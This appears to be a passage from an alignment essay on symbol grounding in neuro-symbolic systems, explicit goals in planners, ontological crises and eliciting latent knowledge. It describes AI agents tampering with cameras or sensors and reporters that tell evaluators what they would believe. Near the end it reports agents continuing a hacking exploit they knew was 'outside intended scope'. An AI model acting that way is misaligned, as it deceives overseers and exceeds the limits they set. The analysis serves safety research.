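Dodge's objection applies here too. The retrieved cases are part of the model's input, but they don't show how the model used them, or whether it used them at all. An inspector can remove a case and rerun the task to see whether the plan changes. This test is useful but takes many runs, because the model's output varies and several cases may have the same effect. Users may not notice what an explanation leaves out. Gates and colleagues found that seeing more of the retrieval process didn't improve people's ratings, and suggested that an opaque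 similarity measure might not make a decision seem less well explained. They found this encouraging for combining case-based reasoning with neural networks, but it is worrying if users are also supposed to check the system for safety.

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a 2025 survey, states that case memories provide "verifiable evidence for imitation", but notes that raw records take a lot of computation to search and take up space in a model's input. Some newer work therefore looks for alternatives to raw records. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) aims to distil professional knowledge from past cases instead of presenting the old answers, and *Beyond Experience Retrieval* (2026) trains a model to generate useful experience instead of looking it up. A person can still read the resulting text, but can no longer check it as a record of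 one event.

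## Neuro-symbolic systems and whether symbols mean what their names say

In most of the systems described so far, people made the link between a word and the thing it stands for. A doctor recorded that a patient had asthma, and an ethicist scored the danger to a person in the road. A system that works from photographs has to make these links itself. This link is called the symbol's grounding, and the difficulty of getting it right has been known as the symbol grounding problem since Stevan Harnad's work in 1990. If the grounding is wrong, a person can read every rule correctly and still misunderstand the system.

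### Labels without meaning

In 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about misleading names in "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", a paper making fun of bad habits among AI researchers that McDermott admitted to sharing. One was the use of "wishful mnemonics", which Ireson-Paine explains as naming part of a program after what its author would like it to do. For example, a researcher might call a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. McDermott's advice, quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), was to call the loop G0034 instead and see whether anyone still believed that it performed some part of understanding. McDermott also gave GOAL as an example, so the warning covers a program with a labelled slot for its goal.

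Wentworth made a broader version of this argument in 2022. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* takes a network much like the lawn example and replaces names such as "season" and "sprinkler" with random strings. The calculations stay the same, and with other names the network could describe how exercise and room temperature affect someone's sleep. Researchers interpreting a neural network might look for a part that responds to trees, and then check that it does so reliably. Wentworth argues that a node labelled "tree" in a logical or probabilistic model needs the same check, and that people are no better at doing it there. He suggests we may be lucky that deep learning is winning, because nobody looks at an unlabelled network and wrongly thinks they understand it.

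Many readers thought this went too far. They replied that a smaller model leaves fewer meanings to work out, and that structure carries meaning even without names. Someone who knows the design of a program that draws letters from pen strokes can tell what kind of thing each part is, whatever the variables are called. An engineer who recognises a standard calculation in unlabelled code can replace it with a tested version without knowing what the numbers stand for. But a program that draws letters is tiny. A model of the whole world, covering everything from the colour of tyres to tricks for solving equations, might be a billion times more complicated, and its structure might no longer help.

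Another reply was that human mistakes are easier to repair. In a hand-built system, "season" may come from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on a valve. If the sensor is on the wrong valve, an engineer can find the mistake and move the sensor. Wentworth agreed that, for systems of the same size, the problem is much worse when the system generates its own structure. But he noted that variables in large human-written programs also stop matching what they are supposed to represent, and that many ordinary bugs are of this kind. He also doubted that hand-coded models could ever do what deep learning does, so a fair competitor would have to learn its structure too.

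The replies seem right about small models that people build by hand, and Wentworth seems right about large ones that learn their own variables. Neuro-symbolic systems fall between these cases, because people write the rules but a neural network learns what the symbols refer to.

### How DeepProbLog adds two digits

DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, connects neural networks to the probabilistic logic language ProbLog. Its standard test is to add two handwritten digits. The training data consist of pairs of images with their sums, and nobody tells the network which digits the images show. For each pair, the system goes through four steps:

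1. *Perceive.* The network gives each image a probability of being each digit from 0 to 9. Suppose it gives the first image a 0.9 chance of being a 3 and 0.1 of being a 5, and the second a 0.8 chance of being a 5 and 0.2 of being a 3.
2. *Combine.* The program multiplies these to get the probability of each pair. It gets 0.72 for 3 and 5, 0.18 for 3 and 3, 0.08 for 5 and 5, and 0.02 for 5 and 3.
3. *Reason.* A written rule states that the answer is the sum of the two digits. The program adds up the probabilities of all pairs with the same sum, which gives 0.74 for 8, 0.18 for 6 and 0.08 for 10.
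4. *Learn.* If the correct sum is 8, gradient descent changes the network's weights to raise the 0.74.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, write the calculation in a general form:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c, K) × p(c | x)

Here x is the input, y is the answer (the label), K is the set of written rules, and the sum runs over every possible combination c of concept values. When the rules give exactly one answer for each combination, p(y | c, K) is 1 for that answer and 0 for all others.

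An answer that contradicts the rules therefore gets zero probability. If a car uses this method with the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian", it will always stop when the network is certain of either one. An ordinary network trained on the same images has no such guarantee.

The weak point is the learning step, which rewards each pair of digits that gives the correct sum in proportion to that pair's current probability. In the example, the pair 3 and 5 gets 97 percent of the credit, and the pair 5 and 3 gets the rest. If the network had initially favoured the wrong pair, training on this example would have reinforced the mistake. Other examples can correct it, but only if the wrong reading gives a wrong sum in at least one of them.

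*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses a training set with two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could misread every digit and still get both sums right, by reading the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 4 and the 2 as a 1.

### Twenty-seven ways to stop at the right time

The 2023 paper defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of mapping inputs to symbols that fits the training labels as well as any other but does not match the true concepts. The system gives the right answers even though its symbols are wrongly grounded. Training for longer can't fix this, because the fit is already as good as it can be.

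Suppose a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and otherwise go. Its camera may show a clear road, a red light, a pedestrian, or both. The network represents each of these four situations with two symbols, red_light and pedestrian, which also have four possible combinations.

The network has to label a clear road "neither", because any other label would make the car stop. It can label each of the other three situations as any of the three combinations that mean "stop", so 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings always produce the right action. One is the intended mapping, and the other 26 are reasoning shortcuts.

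In one of these shortcuts, red_light is on whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian, and pedestrian is never on. A million more images labelled "stop" or "go" would not reveal the mistake. The problem gets worse if the training set never shows a pedestrian and a red light together, because the network can then assign any of the four combinations of the two symbols to that situation, and the number of mappings rises to 36.

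The number of mappings that always give the right answer grows very quickly with more concepts. If M combinations of concepts lead to the same label, they multiply the number of mappings by Mᴹ. For example, if a rule checks whether three binary digits contain an odd number of 1s, four combinations give "odd" and four give "even", so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 mappings always give the right answer.

The car example also shows when mislabelling is easy to repair. Six of the 27 mappings, including the intended one, give each situation a different reading. If the network had swapped red lights and pedestrians, someone who noticed could swap the names back. The other 21 mappings give the same reading to at least two situations, so renaming could not distinguish them.

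### The ambulance

These mistakes are harmless while the car keeps its original task, but they can become harmful when designers reuse the network for another. Marconato and colleagues imagine putting it in an ambulance with one new rule that allows driving through a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the way.

The rule is sensible and anyone can read it. But suppose the network has learned to output red_light instead of pedestrian when it sees a person in the road. In an emergency, the logic then receives red_light without pedestrian, so the ambulance drives at the person.

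The system's explanations would not have revealed the problem. When the original car stopped for a pedestrian, its explanation would have been that the light was red. Formal verification could fail in the same way. An engineer might correctly prove that the ambulance always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is on, but the proof would cover only the symbol, not actual pedestrians. Alignment researchers call the general problem ontology identification, or finding the parts of a system's world model that correspond to the things named in a goal.

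Neuro-symbolic systems can still be useful when they learn reasoning shortcuts. As Marconato and colleagues point out in their 2026 overview, the answers are still accurate on familiar data and still obey the rules, given the symbols the system assigns. But the designers lose trustworthy explanations and concepts they can reuse under new rules, the two properties that made these systems look promising for alignment.

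### How often it happens

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog and two other neuro-symbolic methods, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, to see whether shortcuts are rare in practice. The Semantic Loss penalises a network during training when its outputs break the rules. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth.

The researchers first used training data that covered every combination of concepts, and trained 30 models of each kind that got nearly all the labels right. On the task with three binary digits, every model had learned a shortcut. On digit addition, 97 percent of the DeepProbLog models, 83 percent of the Semantic Loss models and all the Logic Tensor Networks had learned one. When they changed the design so that the network handled each concept separately, none of the models learned a shortcut.

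That change was not enough when the training data had gaps. In another test, the models were trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. This let a network swap even and odd digits and still get the sums right. Three systems did well on the sums but misread nearly every digit. On F1, a score out of 100 that falls with missed cases and false alarms, DeepProbLog scored 85.1 on the sums and 0.1 on the digits, the Semantic Loss 99.3 and 0.2, and Logic Tensor Networks 98.1 and 0.3.

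The result was less extreme on real driving scenes. On dashcam images with 21 concepts, such as red lights and obstacles, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the permitted actions and 39.4 on the concepts.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) made such tests easier to run with rsbench, the suite presented in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. They used its computer-generated traffic scenes to try the ambulance example, comparing two neuro-symbolic systems with three others: a concept bottleneck model, an ordinary neural network, and a network built on CLIP, a model already trained on images and text. The concept bottleneck model, a neural network with a middle layer of named concepts, received labels for some of those concepts. The table gives the systems' F1 scores out of 100.

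| System | Actions | Concepts | Actions under ambulance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Ordinary neural network | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Network built on CLIP | 90 | 43 | 81 |

The concepts in the neuro-symbolic systems were only slightly better than those extracted from the ordinary network. On a puzzle about coloured shapes, DeepProbLog's concepts were worse, scoring 25 against the ordinary network's 33. The extraction method adds noise, so the ordinary network's concepts may be better than its scores indicate. These results support Wentworth's view that a learned variable's name is little evidence of what the variable tracks.

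The ambulance results are harder to interpret. All five systems did worse under the new rules. Performance fell most for the ordinary network and least for the network built on CLIP, although neither has written rules that anyone could change. Good general training in recognising things may have mattered more here than explicit logic.

Neuro-symbolic systems have one clear advantage, which is that designers can sometimes find the ambiguity before training. Bortolotti and colleagues wrote a program, countrss, that counts the mappings that fit given rules and examples. It considers a narrower class of mappings than the count of 27, and a result of 1 means only the intended mapping fits. With complete data, it counted 6 mappings for the rule "all three digits are 1" and 24 for the odd-or-even rule. With a single training example, these rose to 48 or 336 for the first rule, depending on the example,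 and to 192 for the second. The program works on every task in the suite except the real dashcam images.

### Remedies and their costs

The number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the training examples, the training objective and the design of the network. Researchers have tried changing each of these. In the car example, some of the main remedies would have these effects:

- *Label the concepts.* If people mark which images contain a pedestrian, 4 of the 27 mappings remain. If they also mark the red lights, only the intended mapping remains.
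- *Add a task.* If the network also learns from examples of when an ambulance should stop in an emergency, red lights and pedestrians no longer always lead to the same action. This leaves 4 mappings, which differ only in whether they confuse a pedestrian alone with a pedestrian at a red light.
- *Redraw the image.* If a second network has to reconstruct each image from the concepts, the first network can't give two different situations the same reading. This leaves 6 mappings.
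- *Separate the concepts.* If red_light can depend only on the traffic light, and pedestrian only on whether someone is in the road, only the intended mapping remains.

Labelling concepts is the most dependable remedy but also the most tedious. The real driving dataset has 16,082 training images and 21 concepts, so labelling every concept in every image takes 337,722 judgements. Neuro-symbolic learning was attractive partly because people would only need to label the final answers.

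Concept labels can also be wrong. Adding them raised DeepProbLog's concept score on the dashcam images from 39.4 to 60.5, but its action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. The labels did not help with left turns, because many images had the relevant concepts marked as absent when they were present.

Training on a second task worked very well with digits. A network that only has to add can confuse 1 and 3 with 2 and 2, since both pairs make 4. If it also has to multiply, it can't confuse them, because the products are 3 and 4. In the 2023 experiments, all three methods scored about zero on the digits when they learned only addition, and above 98 when they learned addition and multiplication together. Suitable tasks are harder to find outside arithmetic. For the ambulance, designers would need to foresee that someone might later want to treat red lights and pedestrians differently, and collect examples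 in which the difference matters.

The other two remedies are harder to use on realistic images. Redrawing a street scene is much harder than redrawing a digit. Separating the concepts is easy when each digit has its own image, but in a photograph of a street, the network first has to find the traffic light and the people. Getting it to do that reliably would solve most of the grounding problem.

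Combining remedies sometimes helped when one alone did not. On the even and odd digits, DeepProbLog's digit score was 0.1 when the researchers added only some concept labels. It rose to 88.0 when they also encouraged the network to use all the digits about equally often, and to 96.2 when they added image reconstruction. With the same combination, the Semantic Loss reached only 47.2. Marconato and colleagues concluded that there was no general recipe.

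Newer methods are meant to need fewer labels. One gives the network a few known examples of each concept, called prototypes, and has it compare new images with them. Like case-based reasoning, this depends on a good measure of similarity. A person in a wheelchair, for example, may not look much like any of the stored pedestrians. The 2026 overview lists prototypes among the remedies, but still calls effective grounding without a large labelling effort an open problem.

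### When the right grounding is guaranteed

The 2026 overview describes a theorem from 2025 that gives conditions under which a system is guaranteed to learn the intended concepts. Every image must have one correct set of concepts, and every set of concepts must lead to one correct label. Mixing sets of concepts with different labels must also always make the system's answer less certain, as it does in DeepProbLog. If these conditions hold and there are no shortcuts of the kind counted above, any system that fits the labels perfectly has grounded its symbols correctly.

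This result is encouraging for alignment because it suggests a way to get trustworthy symbols without inspecting the network's weights. Designers could keep adding rules, tasks and labels until only one mapping fits. But the theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, and it only covers the kinds of images that appear in training. It also assumes that the designers' list of concepts is enough to determine the right action. If a ball rolls into the road and the system has no concept for that, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the car will slow down for a child running after the ball.

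Where several mappings do fit, a system could at least express uncertainty about its symbols. Suppose a car's camera shows a pedestrian, and the system gives "only a pedestrian" and "only a red light" a probability of 0.5 each. Both readings mean "stop", so the car still stops with certainty, and people can tell from the even split that they shouldn't rely on either symbol. Some researchers now build systems that combine different mappings to express this uncertainty.

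The version of DeepProbLog in the 2023 study can't do this, because it treats the concepts as independent given the image. If it gives red_light and pedestrian a probability of 0.5 each, it also gives "neither" a probability of 0.25, so "stop" gets only 0.75. It can give "stop" a probability of 1 only by giving at least one symbol a probability of 1, even if that symbol is wrong. The same assumption produced the badly wrong probability of rain in the lawn example. Designers can avoid the assumption by letting the concepts depend on one another, though this usually makes the calculations harder.

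### Interpretable by design, on two conditions

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) came out of an October 2026 workshop held by the CNRS, France's national research organisation. It states that people can usually regard neuro-symbolic systems as interpretable by design if the symbolic reasoning has limited complexity and the symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts. A person can then trace an answer back to the symbols behind it, correct a wrong symbol and get a better answer.

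Even then, the trace can show that the car stopped because the pedestrian symbol was on, but not why the network turned it on. Finding that out requires the same tools people would use on any other neural network.

Marra and colleagues give a simple example of what happens without shared meaning. A network receives three images of digits, with only the rule that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0, without learning anything about digits. Shields, which block actions that break a safety rule, can fail in the same way because they can only act on what the system perceives.

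Using concepts from large pretrained models might reduce the amount of labelling needed. According to the workshop paper, these concepts can bring useful knowledge about what words mean, but can also pass on the pretrained model's mistakes. The readable part of the system would then depend on a large neural network for its vocabulary, and people would have to check that network too.

The condition on complexity is also hard to meet, because exact reasoning can take a great deal of computation. The sum in DeepProbLog's formula covers every combination of concepts, which means about 2 million combinations for 21 yes-or-no concepts and about a trillion for 40. Programs can often avoid listing them all by converting the rules into a probabilistic circuit, but, as with Bayesian networks, no known method is fast in the worst case.

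Marra and colleagues nevertheless call it a misconception that neuro-symbolic systems can't scale. Some logic solvers handle problems with millions of variables. Approximate training has worked for protein design on samples with several thousand interacting amino acids. Other methods save time by sampling combinations or running the circuits on graphics processors. The worst case doesn't rule out large systems, but many of these methods give up some accuracy or some of the guarantees.

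That compromise may be acceptable in training, where a rough estimate can be good enough to improve a network's weights, but not for proving that a particular action is safe. One promising approach calculates upper and lower limits on a probability and narrows them for as long as time allows. If a car may act only when the risk of hitting someone is below one in a million, the program can stop as soon as the upper limit falls below that figure. If the car has to act before then, the limits will still be correct, but they won't show whether the action is safe.

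## Writing a goal into an explicit model of the world

Even if every symbol in a system meant exactly what its name suggests, designers would still have to give the system a goal. Neural networks have no labelled place to write one. In a planner, designers can write the goal as a logical formula, and in an influence diagram they can write it as a table of scores.

### A goal as a formula

A classical planner represents the world as a list of facts. It describes each action by the facts the action requires and the facts it changes. The goal is a formula that must be true at the end. Suppose a program looks after a computer with a full disk, and its world model contains four facts:

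file(paper), file(log), on_tape(log), full(disk)

The goal is ¬full(disk), where ¬ means "not". The action delete(x) requires file(x) to be true, and it makes both file(x) and full(disk) false, assuming that deleting any one file frees enough space. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current facts to the goal. It finds two one-step plans, delete(paper) and delete(log).

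Anyone can read this goal, and replacing it takes one line and no retraining. If the descriptions of the actions are right, any plan the planner returns is certain to reach the goal. But the formula gives the planner no reason to delete the log, which is backed up on tape, rather than the paper, which is not.

### A goal as a utility node

A plan either satisfies a formula or fails to, so a formula can't express that one outcome is a little better than another. Influence diagrams can. They are Bayesian networks with two extra kinds of node: decision nodes, which the system sets, and utility nodes, which score the results. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, draw chance variables as circles, decisions as squares and utilities as diamonds. An arrow into a decision means that the system knows the value of that variable when it chooses. For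 each option d, the system calculates the expected utility:

EU(d) = Σ P(o | d, e) × U(o, d)

Here e is what the system has observed, U(o, d) is the score for outcome o under option d, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. The system then picks the option with the highest total.

In the lawn example, suppose a system decides each evening whether to run the sprinkler. Wet grass is worth 10 points and running the sprinkler costs 3. With a 20 percent chance of rain, the options compare as follows:

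- Sprinkler on: the grass gets wet with probability 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.918, so the expected utility is 9.18 − 3 = 6.18.
- Sprinkler off: the grass gets wet with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the expected utility is 1.6.

The system runs the sprinkler. If a forecast raises the chance of rain to 90 percent, running the sprinkler scores 6.81 and leaving it off scores 7.2, so the system leaves it off. During a drought, the owner might raise the cost of running the sprinkler from 3 to 8. Even with a 20 percent chance of rain, running it then scores only 1.18, and the system again leaves it off. The owner has changed one number without changing the system's beliefs about rain.

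This is a real advantage for alignment. An auditor can check the probabilities and the scores separately, which MYCIN's mixed numbers did not allow.

An explicit model also lets designers write a goal about the world rather than just a sensor. Suppose a moisture sensor reports whether the grass is wet, and the system can pour a cup of water over the sensor for a penalty of 0.1 points. If the 10 points depend on the sensor's reading, pouring scores 9.9, more than using the sprinkler. If they depend on the grass, pouring scores 1.5, far less than using the sprinkler. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) argued for goals about the world because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes that designers care about. He contrasted them with the goal of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, which maximises whatever arrives in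 its reward channel.

### Forbidding side effects

The disk example simplifies one in *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), which is named after Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. In the original example, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90 percent does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that have no backup. In another, a construction robot told to repair a pothole does so but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway.

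Weld and Etzioni considered scoring every outcome with a utility function. But then the planner would have to look for the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case it would have to examine all of them. They chose to add two kinds of constraint to an ordinary planner:

- dont-disturb(C) forbids every step that makes C false where it was true at the start.
- restore(C) lets C become false along the way, but C must be true again at the end unless the goal itself rules that out.

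To protect documents, a user could write dont-disturb(on_tape(f) ∨ file(f)), where ∨ means "or". Every file must then either be on tape or still exist. Deleting the log is acceptable, but deleting the paper would make both halves of the condition false. The planner checks each action for such conflicts before adding it to a plan, and it has four ways to deal with one:

1. *Disavow.* If the harmful effect was already true at the start, the action makes no difference and the planner can use it.
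2. *Confront.* If the effect happens only under some condition, the planner makes sure that the condition is false.
3. *Evade.* The planner adds a step that keeps the constraint true.
4. *Refuse.* The planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

The paper exists at the start, and deleting it always destroys it, so the first two options are unavailable. The planner must either copy the paper to tape before deleting it or leave it alone.

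"Restore" is typically used to make the agent recompress a file after uncompressing it for printing. The user's order takes priority over "restore", but "dont-disturb" takes priority over the order. The agent will therefore leave a file uncompressed if it has no other way to obey, but it will refuse to free up the disk if it can only do so by destroying documents. Neither constraint requires it to repair damage that existed before it started. Checking an action against a constraint is also fast, since the time grows only with the number of the action's effects multiplied by the length of the constraint.

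The constraints prevent only the harms that somebody has listed. Suppose the planner also has an action, blank(x), that erases the contents of a file but leaves an empty file with the same name. This frees space, and file(paper) stays true, so the planner can erase the paper without breaking the constraint. A second constraint on the file's contents would prevent this, but somebody would have to think of it first. The road robot would need constraints about tar, oil and parked machinery, as well as predicates to express them.

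The planner also relies on action descriptions that list every fact an action changes. If nobody recorded that a colleague's program reads the log, the planner can't foresee that deleting the log will break that program. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent has complete, correct information and that only its own actions change the world. On a real computer, someone might add a page to the paper after the agent has copied it to tape, and the agent would then delete the only copy of that page.

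Some harms are a matter of degree. Weld and Etzioni pointed out that making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so an agent needs to know how many it may break. They suggested telling it to use as little as possible of any valuable resource, but it might again have to compare every plan to do so. Asimov's law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. An agent with that duty might spend all its time looking for dangers instead of doing its work. Their paper, subtitled "a call to arms", left many questions open, including how to drop the assumption of complete information.

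Arbitrary programs are much harder to check than short plans. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proved that no rulebook based on machine-checkable evidence can approve every program that never performs a forbidden operation while rejecting every program that does.

### When the world model changes

Designers can only write a goal in terms that the system's model contains. A more capable system would improve its model, and some of those terms might disappear. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model. He imagined an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its model is classical physics, which defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If quantum physics replaces that model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not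 include them. The agent still has its goal but can't use it to evaluate anything.

De Blanc's proposal was to translate the goal through a map φ from the new model to the old one. For each new state s, φ gives the probability that s corresponds to each old state t. The new utility is then an average of the old ones:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t)

A program chooses φ and a second map in the opposite direction so that each model can replace the other as accurately as possible. The two models should make the same predictions about what the agent will see and what its actions will do.

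He tested this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor with four positions and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new ends with the old ends, the second position with the old second and the fourth with the old third, and split the middle position almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

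The translation would have been less obvious if the agent's goal had been to stand one step from the right-hand end. The same map would then give the fourth position a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5. That may be a reasonable compromise, but nobody decided that the middle position was half as good. De Blanc described his method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones.

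*Diamond maximizer*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, describes an agent with a much more precise goal, which is to make as much diamond as possible. The amount of diamond is defined as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If designers can't specify this goal, they have little hope of specifying human values.

A companion article, *Ontology identification*, works through an attempt to give an agent the goal of making diamond. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They give the agent unlimited computing power and a world model in which every atom is a basic object, with carbon as type 6. The utility function counts the type-6 objects that are bonded to exactly four others of the same type. Experiments then reveal nuclei and quantum effects. The agent can only consider universes made of basic atoms, so its simplest explanation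 is that a gigantic computer made of such atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to its camera. It therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer. Its behavior would be hard to predict, but it would not be trying to make the diamonds its designers had in mind.

A more sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. The article calls this utility rebinding and says nobody has a formula for it. Rebinding can also involve a choice about values. Carbon-14 has six protons but two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, so the agent must decide whether it counts as carbon. A system that cares about people could face a similar question about chimpanzees if its new model described minds in terms of their parts. It could ask its programmers, but it would first have to work out what in the new model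 corresponds to them.

According to the article, these physics examples are unrealistic, but the problem will probably arise long before an AI discovers new physics. A system only has to find a more efficient way of representing ordinary things. For example, a traffic system might replace its separate variables for pedestrians with the density of the crowd on each stretch of pavement. A rule against hitting a pedestrian would then have nothing to refer to. A network with fixed variables avoids this problem but can't learn better variables.

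Explicit structure could make rebinding easier. The article considers restricting the agent to dynamic Bayesian networks, which model how variables change over time. The arrows in these networks represent causes, so designers might define diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. An arbitrary program has no marked causes to search for. But the restriction could fail, because a network can simulate another program that does the real modelling, and the concept of diamond would then be hidden in that program.

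### Asking a Bayesian network what it knows

If a system's concepts differ from those of its designers, the designers might at least get it to answer questions in human terms. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this possibility with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI considers many sequences of actions and predicts what the vault's camera would show after each. People judge the predicted footage, and the AI carries out a sequence whose footage looks good to them.

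Some of these sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the footage still looks perfect. But the AI could hardly predict that footage correctly without representing the tampering somewhere in its model, so designers would like to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

For their main test case, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the AI predicts with a Bayesian network. This simplified the analysis, but it also gave the designers the kind of world model that supporters of the older methods want. They assumed that people also understand the world through a Bayesian network, but one with different variables. The AI might have a variable for what is at each point in space, whereas a person has a variable for where the diamond is.

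Designers can train the reporter on simple cases in which people know the right answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- The *direct translator* finds the variables that represent the diamond and translates their values into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage, and gives that answer.

They differ only when the footage would deceive people, and those are the cases the designers care about. If the training data contains human mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies them.

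Christiano and colleagues tried several ways to rule out the human simulator. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers and then labels what really happened. But a reporter could learn to reason like an extremely thorough human observer, which would catch every trick a person could invent. It would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

Another idea was to penalise complicated reporters, since a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But if the AI's network is large enough, a translator could be even more complicated. A further proposal was to penalise reporters that wait for the predicted footage before answering, since a translator can find the diamond's variables earlier in the calculation. But a thief might first tamper with the camera, and then take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering is complete,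 a bad reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, and can answer "yes" before the AI has worked out whether the thief takes it.

These counterexamples apply to particular methods and don't prove that the problem has no solution. Christiano and colleagues rejected any method that failed in a single conceivable case, so some of the rejected methods might work in practice. They saw little reason to think they were stuck, and hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022.

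In 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved a narrower but firmer result about training methods that judge a system only by its behaviour and have no preference among equally capable systems. If the evaluators, whether people or programs, are always right during training but would be wrong in some later situation, such a method may produce a system that says what the evaluators would believe instead of what it believes itself. If the evaluators make mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will do this. The proof assumes that people and the AI share the same variables, so the problem remains even when their concepts match.

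The proof doesn't cover methods that look inside the system, so readable internals might make a decisive difference. With a hand-built network, an inspector can query the variable for the diamond without needing a reporter. The problem arises once a network learns its own variables, which it would have to do to know more than its designers. Looking inside also shows some promise for neural networks. In 2023, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* reported that simple probes of a model's internals usually recovered what it knew even when its output was untruthful.

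### Language models and what people mean

The older methods had no source of common sense about what people want. In a story Yudkowsky used to illustrate this, a man asks a wishing device to get his mother further from the centre of a burning building, and the device throws her out of it. He also wanted her alive and unhurt, but he hadn't said so. Weld and Etzioni's disk agent makes the same kind of mistake. People can add the missing conditions one at a time, but they can't be sure they have listed them all.

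Language models have changed this part of the problem. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) pointed out that GPT-4 usually did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He argued that MIRI's researchers had treated two problems as hard: specifying a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and getting an AI to maximise it. He thought GPT-4 was well on the way to solving the first, because people could describe an outcome and ask it whether that outcome was good. He did not claim that GPT-4 had the goal of bringing about good outcomes.

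MIRI's researchers replied that they had never expected an advanced AI to misunderstand human values. Nate Soares recalled people saying that of course an AI could learn what it needed about values from Wikipedia and watching humans, but that "the hard bit is in making it care". Rob Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early.

Much of the argument since then has been about who said what, but each side has also made a substantive point. Barnett distinguished between an AI that privately understands human values and one that people can consult about them. Designers can build the second kind into a larger system, and nothing like it existed when Weld and Etzioni wrote. MIRI replied that a system can contain an excellent account of human values and still use it only to predict what people will do.

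A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording but kept his view. He added that language models both understand instructions and usually carry them out as the user intended, without the rigid literalism that researchers had feared around 2015. A reviewer of the essay agreed that opinion had shifted, writing that in 2007 people in this community had thought it impossible to extract even approximate human values safely in a convenient form, and that by 2023 a language model could do it. Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He writes that current AIs learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in their development, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that those concepts will shape what they aim at.

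A recent incident is evidence for MIRI's side. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. AI agents recognised that people had not intended the attack, and continued anyway. One wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible, that its peers were doing the same and that "We should continue". We can't tell from a single incident how common such behaviour is, but this one does show that knowing what people intend is not enough to make a system comply.

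A language model may be less reliable, even as a judge of outcomes, when another program searches for plans that it will rate highly. Suppose a planner considers ten million plans and the model gives its top rating to twelve, of which two are excellent and ten are terrible. If the planner picks at random among those twelve, it will choose a terrible plan five times out of six, even though the model misrated only one plan in a million. Großmann cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimisation of this kind of proxy first improved the results and then made them worse.

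He also doubts there is a single right target to specify. People's values differ, conflict and change over time, and AI systems may themselves change them. In the lawn example, running the sprinkler might carry a penalty of 3 points for the owner and 8 for neighbours who share the well. An influence diagram makes the choice between these numbers explicit, but someone still has to make it.

### A written goal and the intended one

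The fourth premise was that designers can write a goal into a system and that the system will pursue it as they intend. Designers can write a goal into a planner or an influence diagram, provided the model has the terms the goal needs. They can also write an instruction for a language model in one place and edit it later, but nothing in the model's design guarantees that it will act on the instruction. A planner has a considerable advantage here because it tests every plan against the written goal.

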